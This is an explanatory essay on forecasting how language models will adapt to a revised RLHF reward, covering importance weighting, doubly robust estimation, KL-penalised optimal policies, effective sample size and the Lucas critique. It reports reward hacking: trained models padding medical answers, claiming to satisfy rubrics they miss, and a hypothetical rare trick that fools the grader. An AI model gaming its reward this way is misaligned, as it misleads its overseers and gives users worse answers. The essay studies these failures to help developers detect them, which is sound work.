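# Backtesting a New Reward Function When Agents Will Adapt to It

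## What a backtest of a reward function measures

A reward function assigns a number to each of an agent's actions, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to take high-scoring actions more often. Language model developers revise their reward functions frequently, and before each revision they want to know how the next model will behave. In a backtest, they try to predict this from existing records alone by calculating how the new reward would have scored past behaviour. The term comes from finance, where traders test a strategy on past prices. A small trader can assume that using the strategy would not have changed those prices, but developers can't assume that a new reward would leave behaviour unchanged, because rewards are meant to change it.

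Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers health questions. Its reward comes from a rubric, which is a written list of weighted criteria. A second language model (the grader) checks each response against the rubric and adds up the points. Reviewers complain that excellent answers score the same as adequate ones. The team adds a criterion that gives points for naming the warning signs that call for urgent care, then re-scores last month's responses with the longer rubric. The answers the reviewers liked best now score highest.

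That finding is real, but it concerns last month's model. That model got no reward for naming warning signs, and it mostly named them in answers that were careful in other ways too. The next model will earn points for naming them whether or not the rest of the answer is good.

### How a reward gets into a language model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. A pretrained model can only continue text, so the recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers until it responds to questions. InstructGPT needed about 10,000 examples for this step.

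Next comes a reward signal. In the original recipe this is a reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a language model with a single number as its output learns to score the preferred response higher. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard statistical form, in which x is the prompt and y and y′ are the two responses:

P(people prefer y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

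A lead of one point therefore corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. A team that re-scores its log with a new reward model of this kind learns nothing from a rise in the average score. It can learn only from the order of responses to the same prompt and the gaps between their scores.

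Reward models are now used alongside other signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives to human feedback, automatic checks and rubrics. An automatic check might compare a mathematical answer with a known solution, while rubrics are for open-ended tasks with no single right answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) defines the usual rubric reward as the sum of the weights of the criteria that the grader finds in the response, divided by the total of the positive weights and clipped to between 0 and 1. Production systems combine several signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's rewards include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the behaviour the model learns.

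Reinforcement learning itself is the last step. The model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward signal scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left to itself, this process can carry the model a long way from where it started, so most implementations subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence. For two policies p and q, where a policy is the rule that gives each possible response its probability, the divergence is

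KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y)), summed over all responses y

The KL divergence between two policies, KL(p ‖ q), is zero when they are identical and grows fast when p often produces responses that q almost never would. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Training maximises the average reward minus β · KL(p ‖ q), where p is the policy being trained and q is a reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the reference and leaves it less free to pursue reward. Liu and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving.

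Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function, without doing the intended task. Developers can also use a reward function to select responses without any training. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses from a policy and keep the one with the highest reward.

### Three questions with one name

The old reward is r₀ and the new one is r₁. The logged policy p₀ produced the responses on file, and the adapted policy p₁ is whatever behaviour results once r₁ is in force. V is the true value of a response, which the reward is meant to represent. Nobody can measure V completely, so teams approximate it with expert review or another measure not used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for instance, quantifies reward hacking as the gap between the training reward and a quality signal independent of both the training grader and the rubric.

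People who speak of backtesting a reward may have any of these questions in mind:

- **A.** How does old behaviour score under r₁? This is the average of r₁ over responses from p₀, or any comparison of r₁ with r₀ or V on those same responses.
- **B.** How would a known, fixed alternative policy score under r₁? This is the average of r₁ over responses from some policy q, such as an older model.
- **C.** How good, by V, will behaviour be after agents have adapted to r₁? This is the average of V over responses from p₁.

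The team can answer A directly by re-scoring the log, since it holds all the responses and the team has the new grader. The log has the wrong mixture of responses for B, but importance weighting can often correct this by weighting each response by how much more or less likely q is to produce it than the policy that generated the log.

Teams mostly compute A but want to know C, which is harder to estimate for two reasons. First, the policy p₁ doesn't exist yet, and it depends on r₁, so each redraft of the rubric leads to a different p₁. Second, C is measured by V instead of r₁. Even a perfect forecast of p₁'s score under r₁ wouldn't determine C, because training raises that score whether or not the responses get better.

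### A table in which A improves and C gets worse

This example uses one prompt, a parent's question about a feverish child, and four kinds of response. All the numbers are invented. The old rubric r₀ gives one point for a kind tone and two for stating the right next step. The new rubric r₁ adds a point for each warning sign named, up to three (the table leaves the points undivided). V is a careful reviewer's mark out of ten.

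| Response | r₀ | r₁ | V | Share in log (p₀) | Share after training, β = 1 | Share after training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right next step, two relevant warning signs | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30% | 78% | 35% |
| Right next step, no warning signs | 3 | 3 | 7 | 40% | 14% | 0% |
| Vague advice, no warning signs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 29% | 1% | 0% |
| A page of warning signs, next step buried at the end | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1% | 7% | 65% |
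| *Average r₁* | | | | 3.1 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| *Average V* | | | | 6.4 | 8.8 | 4.2 |

The backtest looks good. The best answers score the same as the adequate ones under r₀, but two points higher under r₁. Across the log, the correlation between reward and true value rises from 0.89 under r₀ to 0.92 under r₁. Question B is also easy to answer. An older model that produces the four kinds of answer in shares of 10, 60, 30 and 0 per cent would average 2.6 points under r₁.

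The last two columns come from the training objective. If p₀ serves as the reference policy and training finds the exact optimum, the adapted policy is

p₁(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r₁(y) / β)

so each response keeps its old share, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With β = 1 the policy moves 0.7 nats from p₀, the good answers crowd out the vague ones, and average true value climbs from 6.4 to 8.8. With β = 0.25 it moves 2.7 nats. The page-long list, which has a one-point lead over the best answer, now takes up two thirds of the output, and true value drops to 4.2. (This is over-optimisation, where the reward still rises while true value falls.) The log, the two rubrics and the answer to A are the same in both cases. C goes up in one and down in the other because of β, a training setting that appears nowhere in the backtest.

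The damaging response makes up 1% of the log, so a team that re-scored fifty responses at random would have about a 60% chance of missing it. The problem is worse in real logs than in the table, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, and a month of traffic contains only a small fraction of the responses that training could make more common.

### The same split in real systems

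*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this split. It calls a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, and it defines hacking as when a policy optimised for the proxy earns lower true reward than the base policy. In the notation above, the first condition is a favourable answer to A and the second is a bad answer to C.

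One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy reward is average speed, and the true reward is the negative of total commute time. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. A policy trained on speed alone learned to block the motorway on-ramps, so that cars already on the motorway moved freely and the others never got on. True reward fell from about −2,300 to about −57,000. Logs of ordinary driving would have been little help in predicting this, because human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp for good. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) states formally that a correlation measured under a reference policy places no constraint on the true reward in states that policy never visits.

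The dependence on β appears in real training too. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger one to stand in for V. On the larger model, the base policy scored 16.4, the policy trained without any penalty scored 9.2, and the policy trained with the best-tuned KL penalty scored 16.8. A larger reward model is a weak substitute for human judgement, so I would not rely on the size of these differences, but their signs match the table.

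Training on medical rubrics has failed in much the same way as the invented example. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training a small open model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long, and one gave the instruction to call an ambulance only after more than 2,000 characters. A language model graded the answers on both scales, and the main runs used no KL penalty. When the penalty was raised, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered only once the model had stopped learning.

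*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares a model before and after training on medical questions with a strong grader. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and far less concise. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics examined rewarded a response for containing something, and only 8.6% went to correctness or to the absence of something unwanted. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and each configuration had a single training run.

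Some adapted behaviour would be hard to find in any earlier log. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that, during rubric training, increasingly claimed its response met the rubric, even when the derivation the prompt had asked for was missing. The grader could give such responses high scores. A model that has never trained on a rubric has little reason to make such claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a more familiar behaviour, in which models learn to add filler to satisfy criteria about completeness.

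A good backtest is not a bad sign despite these problems. On writing tasks, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that judges without a rubric preferred the trained model almost every time. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) reports that its rubrics scored higher on measured quality than the alternatives and also trained the best policies. A and C often move together, but A alone doesn't show when they will diverge.

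### Who adapts

The first agent to adapt is the model in training. It does so without foresight or intent, because training updates reinforce whatever scored well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a surge of goblin metaphors in the company's models to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. When staff compared outputs from training, that reward favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison takes little effort and might have exposed the bias early if someone had thought to search for those words. But the metaphors also became more common, by nearly the same proportion, in responses without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward had never applied. Re-scoring only the Nerdy responses would have missed that increase.

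People adapt as well. Applicants who learn that a selection score now counts essays more heavily will spend more time on them. Human graders given new guidelines learn which judgements pass review. Users change what they ask once an assistant answers differently, so the prompts change as well as the responses. Where users' thumbs-up clicks feed the reward, their reactions also become part of r₁. Unlike a model in training, people can respond to a rule before it takes effect if they hear of it in time.

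People also change for reasons other than adaptation. Lambert points out that human preferences drift constantly, and may shift even while one person labels a long run of examples. This drift would happen under the old reward too.

When backtesting with access to a language model, the team can compute the probability p₀ assigned to each logged response, and so how far another model departs from p₀. No such probabilities are recorded for people such as applicants, graders and users, so the team has to estimate them from behaviour.

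## What logged behaviour can predict about a new reward

Besides answering questions A and B, a log can give a first estimate for question C. A team can get this estimate by weighting the logged responses according to the training objective, which gives a preview of the adapted policy. Like any estimate made from a log, it works only for behaviour that the log already contains in reasonable amounts.

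### Replaying a log and reweighting it

The simplest way to reuse old data is to replay it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an image classifier. Engineers can find out how a new classifier would have done last month by running it on last month's labelled images and averaging its errors. This works because they know every step between the change and the measurement. The same is true of re-scoring logged responses with r₁, since the team has both. Re-scoring reliably reveals a criterion that the grader awards to every response, or a weight that puts bad answers above good ones.

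Replay fails when a change affects the outcome through an unknown mechanism. Bottou and his co-authors worked on the advertisements in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Nobody had an equation for when a user clicks, so they could not compute what a user would have done with a different page. But they could count the logged pages that a different system would also have produced, giving more weight to those it would have produced more often.

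This is importance weighting. For a known alternative policy q, with q(y|x) as the probability that it gives response y to prompt x, the estimate is

average of v under q ≈ (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · vᵢ, where wᵢ = q(yᵢ|xᵢ) / p₀(yᵢ|xᵢ)

Here v is anything recorded about a response, such as a click, a reward or a reviewer's mark. In the invented example of the feverish child, the older model gives the four kinds of answer in shares of 10, 60, 30 and 0 per cent, while the log has 30, 40, 29 and 1. Dividing the older model's shares by the log's gives weights of 0.33, 1.5, 1.03 and 0. Applying these weights to r₁ gives the 2.6 points already calculated. Applying them to the reviewer's marks gives the older model an average true value of 5.8, against 6.4 for the current model, without the reviewer having to read any of the older model's responses.

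If the older model still runs, the team can skip the weights and score fresh responses from it with r₁. For language models, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes between using logs alone, scoring fresh responses with a calibrated judge, and combining the two. Weights are most useful for quantities that are expensive or impossible to collect again, such as expert marks and users' reactions.

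Bing's advertising system provided a good test of predictions from logged behaviour. The system set a reserve, the minimum score an advertisement needed for a prominent position above the search results. For five weeks, engineers multiplied the reserves on a slice of traffic by a random number, which fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They then reweighted the resulting 22 million pages to estimate the effects of other reserve levels. Over the same weeks, a separate slice of traffic ran with reserves about 18% lower. The estimates for advertisements shown, clicks and revenue closely matched the results from that slice. The estimates became much less certain for reserve levels outside the range the random numbers had covered.

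The engineers had to add randomness, which meant showing a few more advertisements per page. A language model usually samples its responses at random anyway, so each one comes with a probability. But as *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) points out, the software that generates responses is typically not the software that trains the model, so the two can compute different values of p₀(y|x).

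Long responses are a bigger difficulty. The weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of this product grows exponentially with the number of tokens. Two models that differ by a hundredth of a nat per token are 5 nats apart after 500 tokens. A few responses then account for nearly all the total weight. For this reason, *OTROPE* (2026) proposes an evaluation method that doesn't use probability ratios.

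The usual remedy is to limit the weights. Bottou and his co-authors set any weight above a ceiling to zero, and found that the fifth-largest weight in the data consistently worked well as the ceiling. They also split the remaining uncertainty by cause. Part of it comes from having too few records, and collecting more of the same data will reduce it. The rest comes from behaviour that the old system rarely produced. More of the same data does little to reduce this part, so the team has to change how it collects data.

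Importance weighting has already proved useful in RLHF. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025) used the old human comparisons to retrain the reward model partway through training. They weighted each pair by how much more likely the current policy was to write both responses than the policy that generated them. This beat standard RLHF on a summarisation task and a chatbot task without any new labels. Their bound on the reward model's error is proportional to the largest weight, so the guarantee weakens as the current policy moves away from the original one. They also observe that the formal condition for importance weighting always holds for language models, since no response has a probability of exactly zero, but a log of 10,000 responses may still contain hardly any that the current policy is likely to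 write.

### Doubly robust estimation

Instead of weighting records, a team can train a model to predict the outcome of any response and average its predictions over what q would write. The estimate is steady but inherits every error in the prediction model. Importance weighting has the opposite problem, with little bias when the probabilities are right but a lot of noise. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two. In the notation used here, their estimator is

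average of v under q ≈ (1/n) · Σ [ v̂(xᵢ, q) + wᵢ · (vᵢ − v̂(xᵢ, yᵢ)) ]

where v̂(x, y) is the predicted outcome for one response and v̂(x, q) is the average prediction over the responses q would give to that prompt. The estimator starts from the prediction. Wherever the log has a real outcome, it measures how wrong the prediction was and adds the weighted error back.

The combined estimate is unbiased if the predictions are right, because their errors average out to zero however they are weighted, or if the weights are right, because the correction then removes any bias in the predictions. When both are somewhat wrong, the bias is the average product of the two errors. Suppose a prediction model overrates every response by 0.5 marks out of ten and the recorded probabilities are off by 10%. For a policy with a true average of 5.8, predictions alone would be wrong by 0.5 and weights alone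 by about 0.6, but the combined estimate by only 0.05.

Dudík, Langford and Li tested this on nine public classification datasets. They made each dataset resemble a log by hiding all but one randomly chosen outcome per example, then compared the estimates with the full data. Estimates from predictions alone were badly biased. The other two methods were unbiased, and the doubly robust one had the smaller error. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, a longer study by Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), also found that the doubly robust method had lower variance and led to better policies when its estimates guided the choice. Liu and colleagues have since described a preference-training method based on the same idea, which stays consistent if either the preference model or the model of the reference policy is correct.

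For a reward change, v̂ would typically come from a language model judge, and the real outcomes would be experts' marks on a sample of logged responses. *Causal Judge Evaluation* warns that a judge's errors can differ between policies. A judge that overrates sycophantic answers, for instance, may rank a sycophantic policy above a better one. The doubly robust correction can fix this only if experts have marked enough sycophantic answers in the log.

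### Using the log to preview adaptation

A log can help answer Question C because, under the formula behind the last two columns of the feverish-child table, the ideal adapted policy is a reweighted version of the old one.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. For a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise

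Σ p(y) · r₁(y) − β · Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / p₀(y)), where the p(y) sum to one

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. Differentiating with respect to p(y), with a multiplier λ for the constraint, therefore gives

r₁(y) − β · (log(p(y) / p₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for p(y) gives p₁(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r₁(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as an update of beliefs, in which p₀ is the prior and the exponential of the reward is the evidence. In this ideal case training invents nothing. It only changes how often the model gives each response that it could already give.

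A log is a sample from p₀. To preview p₁, the team weights each logged response in proportion to exp(r₁/β). The team doesn't need to know p₀(y|x), because it cancels out of the weights. In this respect, the preview is easier to calculate than an answer to question B.

In the feverish-child example, a log of 10,000 responses would contain about a hundred of the page-long lists. Reweighting the log with β = 0.25 gives the same result as training did in the table, with the lists taking over and true value falling. This would have clearly shown the team the danger, even though re-scoring the same log gave a reassuring result. The team would still need a reviewer's marks for some of the lists, but it could identify which responses to send by looking for those that gain the most weight.

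For light training, a simpler calculation is enough. Let f be any measurable feature of a response, such as its length, the presence of a word or its true value. Under the ideal policy,

rate of change of the average of f as 1/β increases = covariance of f and r₁

At the very start of training, the covariance is the one in the log. Features that accompany high reward in the log become more common, and true value rises if it correlates with reward. This happened in the example, where r₁ and true value are strongly correlated in the log and light training improved the answers. A favourable answer to A is therefore a forecast for the first stretch of training. The forecast includes features that merely accompany quality as well as those that cause it, and the difference matters once agents can produce an accompanying feature without the quality.

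A real preview needs two adjustments. The first concerns the starting point. If the team will retrain from an earlier reference model instead of the deployed one, the exponential weights apply to the reference model's responses. There is a convenient shortcut if the deployed model is close to the ideal policy for r₀ with the same reference and the same β. Dividing one solution by the other leaves

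p₁(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp((r₁(y) − r₀(y)) / β)

so the team can weight its log by the change in reward. The other adjustment is that Z differs from prompt to prompt. Many logs hold one response per prompt, and a team that pools them will mostly give weight to prompts on which high scores are easy. It needs several responses to each prompt, which it can usually get by running the old model again.

In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) used the same principle to imitate reinforcement learning on models they could not train. Their method runs several copies of an unchanged agent on a task. At intervals, a small model trained on earlier runs predicts each copy's future reward, and the method drops copies with poor prospects and duplicates those with good ones. In online shopping, science and crafting tasks it consistently beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat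 a standard reinforcement learning method. Because the experiments measured task success, they are good evidence that reweighting finds high-reward behaviour, but weaker evidence that it finds the same behaviour as training.

Actual training also departs from the ideal. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several recent projects that got better results with no KL penalty at all. Without one, as Korbak and his co-authors show, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response or responses. No training run gets that far, so a team in this position could choose the β that gives the KL divergence its runs usually reach. (Best-of-n selection is another way to preview a reward without training.)

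### How much of the log is left after reweighting

If a few responses hold most of the weight after reweighting, an average over 10,000 responses is about as noisy as an average over those few. The effective sample size is the number of responses drawn directly from the new policy that would give an equally precise estimate. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) gives the usual approximation, 1 / Σ w̄ᵢ², where the weights w̄ᵢ sum to one. For 10,000 responses, this equals 10,000 when the weights are equal and falls toward 1 as a single weight comes to dominate.

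The expected loss is easy to work out if r₁ follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution in the log, with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a normal curve by exp(r₁/β) gives another normal curve of the same width, shifted upwards by σ²/β. The KL divergence between the two is σ²/(2β²). If the weights average one, their average square is exp(σ²/β²), which equals exp(2·KL). Dividing n by that number gives

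effective sample size = n · exp(−2·KL)

The table applies this to 10,000 logged responses to one prompt.

| KL from logged policy (nats) | Effective sample size | Logged responses that score above the adapted policy's average | Adapted responses that score above the best one in a typical log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,679 | 1,587 | 0.2% |
| 1.8 | 273 | 289 | 3% |
| 3 | 25 | 72 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 25% |
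| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.04 | 73% |

When the adapted policy is 1.8 nats from the logged one, 10,000 logged responses per prompt give an effective sample of 273, enough for a useful average. At 5 nats the effective sample is less than one, and a quarter of the adapted policy's responses would score higher than any in the log. With only 16 logged responses per prompt, the effective sample is less than half a response even at 1.8 nats.

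Effective sample size is pessimistic because it depends on the variance of the weights, which a few extreme values can dominate. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that roughly exp(KL) samples are needed, give or take a factor that depends on the spread of the log weights. At 5 nats, exp(KL) is about 148, but in the Gaussian case one standard deviation of the log weights multiplies or divides that figure by about 24. Ten thousand logged responses might therefore give a rough estimate of the adapted policy's average reward. The estimate would tend to be too low because the log lacks the highest-scoring responses, which are also the most likely to involve reward hacking.

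There is some evidence for the Gaussian assumption, but it comes from learned reward models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used an open reward model to score 16,000 short texts from a 7-billion-parameter chat model and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. Korbak et al. provide indirect support by citing an earlier finding that reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, since average reward rises by σ·√(2·KL) in the Gaussian case. A rubric with five criteria can produce only a limited set of scores, so a team using one should calculate the weights from its own log instead of relying on the formula.

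The forecast can fail completely if rewards have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme scores are much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa and his co-authors prove that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero and no gain in true value. These policies do so by very occasionally producing responses with extremely high scores. A small KL divergence would then not guarantee that the log covers the behaviour that earns the reward.

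### A trick used once in a million responses

In the calculations above, the drop in effective sample size at least gives a warning. Rare behaviour can make the preview fail without any warning. Suppose one response in a million uses a trick that fools the grader and earns 16β more reward than the other responses, which all score the same.

If the trick appears in one in a million responses, the chance that a log of 10,000 responses contains it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. The ideal adapted policy multiplies the trick's odds by exp(16), or about 8.9 million. This raises the odds from one in a million to 8.9 to 1, so the trick makes up about 90% of the adapted policy's responses.

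In 99 logs out of 100, the trick is absent, so every weight is equal, the preview shows no change in behaviour, and the effective sample size is the full 10,000. In the remaining log, the single example of the trick receives 99.9% of the weight, and the effective sample size falls to about 1. The estimate of 99.9% is also wrong, but anyone who read that one response would find the flaw.

Chatterjee and Diaconis construct almost the same case to show the limits of their own diagnostic, which measures how much of the total weight belongs to the heaviest sample. In their example, half of the new distribution sits on a single point that the old one rarely produces. Until that point is sampled, the diagnostic shows no problem, because it uses only the weights of points already in the sample. For rare events, the required sample size is exp(KL), with the divergence calculated for the event alone.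 *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates and refines this condition. By this measure the trick is 13.8 nats away from the log, which makes the required sample size exp(13.8), or about a million responses. To have a 95% chance of seeing the trick once, the team would need about three million.

Behaviour can also be too rare for training to find. Kwa and his co-authors searched for token sequences with the highest possible score on the same reward model. The best one beat the chat model's average reward by 1.9 points, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. It would make up half of an ideal policy's output only if β were as low as 0.0014. With 10,000 logged responses and an advantage of 16β, the behaviour that backtests miss and training amplifies is roughly anything that occurs between once in ten thousand and once in ten million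 responses.

A bounded reward narrows the gap because it limits how much more common any response can become. If every score lies between 0 and 1, as with the usual rubric reward, the limit is a factor of exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a trick found in one in a million responses could grow to at most about 2% of the ideal policy's output. With β = 0.05, the factor is nearly 500 million, which is too large for the bound to help.

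### Auditing recorded training outputs

OpenAI's investigation of the goblin metaphors shows that a log can reveal a habit when someone examines the right feature. The company first measured the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of the model's verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

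The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff looked at where it came from. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate per response in other responses. The staff then made the comparison of training outputs described earlier, in which the Nerdy reward favoured the creature words in 76.2% of datasets.

This audit applies the covariance calculation, with the word as the feature. Comparing outputs for the same task matters because a fantasy story is more likely to mention goblins and may score well for unrelated reasons. Training records also suit this kind of audit better than an ordinary log, because they contain many attempts at each task and come from a policy that has already begun to adapt. A habit that was too rare to measure at the start may have become common enough by then.

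However, OpenAI found the cause only after it had started training GPT-5.5, and that model picked up the habit too. Nobody would have thought to test for goblins when the Nerdy reward was new. A team could instead run the audit's comparison on every common word and phrase, though it would probably find many harmless associations along with the useful ones.

The metaphors also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, which is harder to predict from a log. In the ideal solution, each prompt has its own reweighting, so the policy doesn't change where the reward never applies. The preview would therefore have shown no change in those responses. But the same model parameters produce both kinds of response, and a change learned in one setting can carry over to another. OpenAI also describes a second route, through outputs from reinforcement learning that went into later fine-tuning data.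 A search of GPT-5.5's data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics.

### Advertisers who change their bids

People's reactions are missing from the log for a different reason. When Bing changed its reserves, advertisers could change their bids in response. Bottou and his co-authors assumed that they didn't when producing the estimates that matched the live test, which were of what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They recommend tracking other measures alongside revenue, such as human ratings of the advertisements' relevance, to catch changes that earn money now but drive people away later.

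They also propose a way to estimate how advertisers would react. It assumes that active advertisers have settled on bids that suit them, so the extra clicks from bidding slightly more would be worth exactly what they cost. Bing can measure the extra clicks and the extra cost by randomising its own scores, and so work out what a click is worth to each advertiser. If that value stays the same when the reserves change, the bids that would suit each advertiser under the new reserves can be found by solving a set of linear equations.

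The method covers only small changes. It can't include advertisers who would start bidding under the new rules, and it has too little data on those whose ads rarely appear. Bottou and his co-authors present it as a programme that nobody had yet fully carried out. It also depends on what advertisers want, which no log records, and assumes that this stays fixed while their bids change.

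## The Lucas critique of forecasts from past behaviour

Bing's engineers hoped to predict new bids from something that wouldn't change with the rules, the value of a click to each advertiser. Macroeconomists have debated the same idea since the 1970s. They wanted to predict how households and firms would respond to a new tax or monetary policy, but all their records came from periods with other policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas made what economists call the Lucas critique, arguing that the standard use of those records could not predict the response.

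The models he criticised have the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y is the state of the economy, such as output and prices; x is the government's choices, such as tax rates; and e is random shocks. F is a set of equations for consumption, investment, wages and so on, and θ is the list of numbers in those equations, such as the share of extra income that households spend. Economists chose F in advance and estimated θ from past data. They then put different future paths of x into the model and compared the results.

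This works only if θ stays the same whatever the government does. Lucas pointed out that θ summarises people's decisions. A household deciding how much to spend has to predict its future income, which depends on future taxes. If it decides as well as it can, its spending rule suits the taxes it expects. When the government starts setting taxes differently and the household finds out, a different spending rule suits it better, and θ changes. Holding θ fixed amounts to assuming that people's expectations never respond to what the government does.

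Better estimates can't solve this problem. Lucas was comparing the true θ before a policy change with the true θ afterwards, so an economist who used unlimited data to estimate the old θ perfectly would still get the new one wrong. Similarly, a larger log of behaviour under the old reward can't correct for how agents change their behaviour under the new one.

Lucas also did not accept good short-term forecasts as evidence that a model could evaluate policies. If θ were fixed, they would be good evidence, because a model could keep predicting the next quarter accurately only if it had F and θ nearly right. But forecasters re-estimated their equations often, and they adjusted them whenever recent predictions had been consistently too high or too low. They also made little use of data from before 1947, which would have been valuable if θ had been constant. These habits make sense if θ drifts.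 A forecaster who keeps up with the drift can predict the next quarter well and still know almost nothing about the long-run effects of a policy.

The resulting errors can be large, and they can go in either direction. Lucas reworked a study of American tax credits for business investment that had treated each credit as permanent. A temporary credit gives firms an extra reason to invest, because they can bring purchases forward before it ends. He considered a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, with a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%. Its effect on investment came out about 4.5 times as large as the study's method would give. (He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and expected a more realistic delay to reduce the ratio somewhat.)

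### The Phillips curve

The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists inferred from it that a government could create more jobs by accepting more inflation. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, gives this inference as the classic example of the mistake.

Lucas explained how the curve could appear in the data without offering any such trade-off. A supplier who sees the price of its product rise can't tell at once whether all prices are rising or only its own. If only its own price is rising, it should produce more. If all prices are rising, it has no reason to. Unsure which is happening, it produces a little more. Across the economy,

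output = normal output + s · (inflation − expected inflation)

where s is the strength of the response.

Suppose s is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so people expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. An economist who plots many such years will find a stable line, with half a point of extra output for each extra point of inflation. The government now raises inflation to 6% and keeps it there. The economist would predict from this line that output will stay 2% above normal. But once people expect 6%, inflation no longer surprises anyone and output returns to normal. Even s may fall if inflation becomes more erratic, because suppliers will then attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less.

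US inflation reached 12% in December 1974, and unemployment reached 9% the following month. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues note in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (2015) that Lucas had finished a draft by April 1973 and wrote little about current events in the paper. He and Thomas Sargent did not call the decade an "econometric failure on a grand scale" until later. Many Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas was criticising, accepted that policy could change people's behaviour but doubted that this explained the 1970s.

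Lucas claimed little originality. He traced the ideas to Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman, and credited Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen with anticipating his criticisms. Marschak had written in 1953 that a government predicting the effects of its decisions must allow for changes in the structure of the economy, including changes it causes itself, though he thought few policies would cause such changes. Goutsmedt and his co-authors find the argument earlier still, in a 1938 review by Ragnar Frisch, who objected that Tinbergen's equations showed how variables had moved together but not whether those relationships would survive a change elsewhere in the economy.

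Economists call a relationship observed under one set of rules a reduced form. The structure is the set of underlying causes that stay fixed when the rules change. For example, the line relating inflation to output is a reduced form, and the supplier's reason for producing more when its own price rises is part of the structure.

### A correct regression that gives the wrong forecast

Marcellino and Salmon (2001), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, set out the standard version of the argument in three equations. In slightly simplified notation, they are

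y(t+1) = g · E[x(t+1)] + noise

x(t+1) = l · x(t) + noise

y(t+1) = g · l · x(t) + noise

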